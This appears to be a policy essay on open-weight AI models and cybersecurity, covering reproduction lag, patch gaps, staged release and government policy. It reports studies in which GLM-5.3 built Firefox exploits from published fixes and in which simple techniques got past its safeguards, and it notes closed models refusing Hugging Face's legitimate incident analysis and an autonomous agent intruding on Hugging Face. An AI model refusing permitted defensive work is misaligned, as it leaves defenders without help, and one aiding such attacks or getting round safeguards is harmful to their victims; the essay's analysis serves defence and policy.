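Suppose that on 1 January a company releases a closed model that can break into software used by many hospitals. Defenders need nine months in total: two to find the flaws, three to write and test fixes, and four for all the hospitals to install them at a steady rate.

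| Lag | Open-weight model appears | Hospitals protected by then | Average time a hospital is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 May | None | 3 months |
| 7 months | 1 August | Half | 2 weeks |
| 12 months | 1 January, a year later | All | None |

Lengthening the lag from one month to four would halve the average exposure, from six months to three, but every hospital would still be exposed for a time. Lengthening it to seven months would cut the remaining average by five-sixths, to half a month, because half the hospitals would have the fix before attackers could start and the rest would get it soon after.

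The example assumes that the closed model's safeguards hold and that nobody steals its weights. If either assumption fails, attackers can start sooner. But defenders can start before 1 January if the developer gives them early access.

### Attacks built from security fixes

Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could take advantage of this gap. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 only the information available at release and up to 48 hours to build an attack.

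The model succeeded against all six, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. If someone opened the attacker's web page, the attack would have read a file from their computer and sent it to the attacker, without the person clicking on anything. For the most recent versions, one published flaw was not enough, so GLM-5.3 combined it with an unpublished one. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it on 27 October.

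Each successful attack cost about $1,000, but the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000 for the first attack and much less for later ones. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so the Firefox result doesn't show that every browser is equally exposed.

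Such attacks used to take longer. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 published vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit. A company that installed a fix within three weeks would have been safe from most of those attacks, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

Defenders also have much more to fix. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Many of these are good news, since defenders are using AI to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicts that defenders can now win "decisively". That may be right for a well-staffed browser maker, but each fix protects people only after they install it.

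Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, but that is slower than GLM-5.3's attacks. Hospitals and power companies will find this advice harder to follow because they often can't restart their equipment every week.

### Policies under a short and a long lag

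The hospital example gives a rough way to compare policies. The table shows the average exposure after each change, with everything else held constant. With a 12-month lag, exposure is zero in every row.

| Change | Exposure with a four-month lag | Exposure with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 0.5 months |
| The follower holds back its weights for two weeks | 2.5 months | 0.3 months |
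| Hospitals install fixes in two months instead of four | 2 months | None |
| Defenders get the closed model two months before its release | 1.1 months | None |
| Chip controls stop the follower's compute from growing | 0.8 months | None |
| Curbs on distillation double the lag | 0.1 months | None |

The last two rows are optimistic. They assume that the policies take full effect at once and that followers find no way around them.

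Restricting only closed models can delay the spread of a capability until an open-weight model matches it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Such a restriction can hold back a capability for a year if open-weight models lag by 12 months, but with a four-month lag it soon becomes pointless, and defenders who lost access have gone those months without the best tools.

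The open-weight replacement may also have weaker safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

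**Early access for defenders.** Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 appeared about five months after Mythos Preview's announcement, and Fasano and colleagues consider it similarly strong at building complete attacks. Early access is most useful when the reproduction lag is short, but it protects only the software those defenders look after.

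The government now helps choose those organisations. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who told CNBC that officials were deciding which companies could use new models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. A developer could start with a small group and add hospitals, small software projects and foreign defenders later if the lag were long, but with a four-month lag it would need to include them almost immediately.

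Export controls on chips can slow the training of future models, but they can't affect weights that a developer has already published. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build the huge clusters that frontier training needs. By the lag formula, a follower whose compute stopped growing would take about 1.6 times as long to catch up as one that tripled its compute every year. In the hospital example, a four-month lag would grow to more than six months, which would remove most of the exposure, and a seven-month lag would grow to about 11 months, which would remove all of it.

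Data centres could also check who rents their chips. This might catch some attackers as well as developers, because the largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, so most people would have to rent them. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. Customer checks would therefore add a second, temporary delay after the weights are released, and some attackers would avoid the checks by renting chips in countries that don't require them.

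**Curbs on distillation** could considerably lengthen a short lag between a frontier result and its reproduction if followers rely on closed models' outputs for training. Safeguards work before a follower has trained its model, while sanctions usually come after the weights are public and can only discourage the next attempt. If the lag is already long because followers lack chips, curbs may matter less for any one skill, since defenders would have time to prepare anyway.

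**Limits on releasing weights.** A ban works only if the government imposing it has authority over the open-weight developers closest to the frontier. Since American open-weight models trail Chinese ones, an American ban on domestic releases would do little to lengthen the lag, while a Chinese ban would roughly double it. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear controls were extremely costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because bombs need enriched uranium. Model weights are harder to control because they are files that anyone can copy.

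**Filtering dangerous training data.** Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still among the strongest at hacking. Filtering may work better for skills that depend on specialised knowledge, such as making a pathogen, than for hacking, which overlaps heavily with the ordinary programming skills developers want to improve.

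Filtering training data lasts longer than most safeguards because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Its effectiveness doesn't depend on the length of the lag, but every leading open-weight developer would have to filter their data.

**Building resilience.** Installing fixes faster protects people whichever model attackers use, even if the weights leak on the first day. In the hospital example, installing fixes two months faster helps less than giving defenders access two months early, because defenders still need five months to find and fix the flaws. But much of the work of building resilience doesn't need a frontier model and can begin before a new capability appears. Toner's examples include training infrastructure operators, planning for recovery after large cyberattacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. If the lag is short,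 most of this has to be in place before the capability appears.

### Whom withholding delays

Keeping a model closed also delays defenders, who may have fewer ways around the restriction than attackers do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this with three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easily available; and defenders spread across many organisations.

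Under restriction, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy, a distilled model or a foreign release. Each group finds one at a constant average rate, $\lambda$, per year. If a developer releases its model now, the capability this adds to a group by time $t$ is

$$\Delta C = q \, e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $q$ is the model's usefulness to that group and $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute.

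In Commey's baseline, $\lambda$ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, the chance of having found a substitute is 61% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to the defenders (0.50$q$) than to the sophisticated attackers (0.39$q$). But opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability, gain nearly the full $q$. Restriction can thus hold back defenders more than the most skilled attackers and still prevent much ordinary crime.

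Commey also gives the chance that selected defenders put protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at an average rate of $\mu$ per year and the developer never releases the model publicly, the chance is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}.$$

Suppose defenders need nine months on average, as in the hospital example. They finish first 31% of the time if attackers need four months on average, 44% if attackers need seven, and 57% if they need 12. Defenders often finish second even when attackers need 12 months on average, because both times vary widely in this model.

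The full model compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Release the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders access, then release the weights | 31.3% |
| Keep the model closed | 18.3% |
| Release the weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

Keeping the model closed was best in 25.3% of combinations where attackers found substitutes most slowly and in 12.9% where they found them fastest. This supports the view that restriction achieves less as the lag shrinks. But these shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the assumed ranges. The overall share was 32.3% with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones.

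The model also treats the groups' searches as independent, which doesn't fit open-weight reproduction well. When Z.ai publishes a model's weights, sophisticated attackers, opportunists and defenders can all download them on the same day. If the lag is four months, withholding a closed model delays all three groups, including opportunists, by at most about four months. The developer mainly influences which defenders get access during that time.

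### A risk framework for open weights

Developers also need a way to decide when weights are too dangerous to publish. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, proposed one in November. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, so it comes partly from a leading open-weight developer. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if somebody removes the safeguards. The developer can publish the weights with normal documentation and safety practices.
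- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer it only as a service while it evaluates the risk.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, such as certain abilities in cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer suspends the release.

To place a model, the developer considers where people could run it, who could misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw published weights. They also want developers to test the most dangerous version a skilled attacker could make by retraining the model, not only the version they plan to publish. Some safeguards are very weak under this test. Retraining on as few as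 ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

Because the framework accounts for society's ability to cope, a developer could move the same model from yellow to green once defenders have prepared. This makes the adaptation window part of the release decision. Somebody also has to measure how prepared society is, and developers have a commercial reason to be optimistic about that.

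Another part of the framework could be too lenient. It recommends lighter measures for models well below the closed frontier because they add less to existing risk. But a model far below the frontier may still be able to attack a hospital, particularly if closed models have advanced quickly. The red lines are meant to catch such cases, so a developer should apply them before comparing its model with the frontier.

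Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to withhold the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The delay was more cautious than publishing immediately, but it gave defenders little time, and the safeguards Z.ai tested during it were easy to bypass.

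### The case for and against restriction

The main argument for restriction is that a developer who waits can still publish later, but can't recall the copies after a release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, says that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. This suggests that open-weight models already contribute to serious crime, though it doesn't show whether the attacker could have done the same with other tools.

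Opponents of restriction answer that another country will publish if theirs does not. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This is a strong objection to an American ban while Chinese models are ahead, but a weaker one to coordinated limits or to a short delay that gives defenders time to prepare.

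Defenders also use open-weight models. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to Commey, the company tried to analyse over 17,000 recorded actions with closed models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Developers of closed models could solve the refusal problem by giving verified incident responders wider access, but the responders would still have to send sensitive records to another company.

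Restriction can also concentrate power in the few companies and governments that control the best models. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let poorer countries and smaller organisations study, adapt and help govern AI. A government that wanted to stop everybody from copying a widely available capability would also need very intrusive surveillance. Just Security adds that export controls on open weights would require developers to check their customers, which would end open access.

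These objections count most heavily against permanent bans. Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as developers of closed models do. A short lag strengthens this argument, because a safety rule that covers only closed models leaves out open models that may be equally capable a few months later.

### Government policy in December 2026

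The United States supports open-weight models in general but opposes some of the ways Chinese developers make them. In July, according to Axios, the administration distinguished ordinary distillation from covert, large-scale copying, which it called theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with the firms on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Z.ai was already on the list. The new limits on overseas computing power followed in November.

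American safety testing mostly covers closed models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a White House framework from August asks companies to submit closed models with the most advanced hacking skills for voluntary testing before release. The framework excludes American open-weight models, although the government may add them if their abilities jump. That month, the White House also left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

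In November, officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes the rule as a way to discourage companies from using these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The House committees recommended building an American alternative, tracking which models companies run, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit distillation. Disclosure would help companies find and replace risky software, but it wouldn't affect attackers who download the same weights.

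China promotes open-weight models at home and abroad. Since 2023, it has also required public AI services to meet rules on content, privacy and labelling, and some services must pass security assessments. Those rules give it no control over copies of the weights in other countries. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing appeared to be considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so any restrictions in place by then did not stop one of the most capable releases.

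The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless their models pose a "systemic risk". Developers of models that do must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can designate others.

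A fixed compute threshold works less well as training becomes more efficient. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 and Kimi K2.5 both took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, although Kimi K2.5 performed almost as well as closed models that probably took far more. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights on each token, so it would have passed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training. The duties also can't restore control over weights that are already public, which is one reason *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls current governance frameworks poorly equipped for advanced open-weight models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) proposes combining technical safeguards with new standards and better preparation across society.
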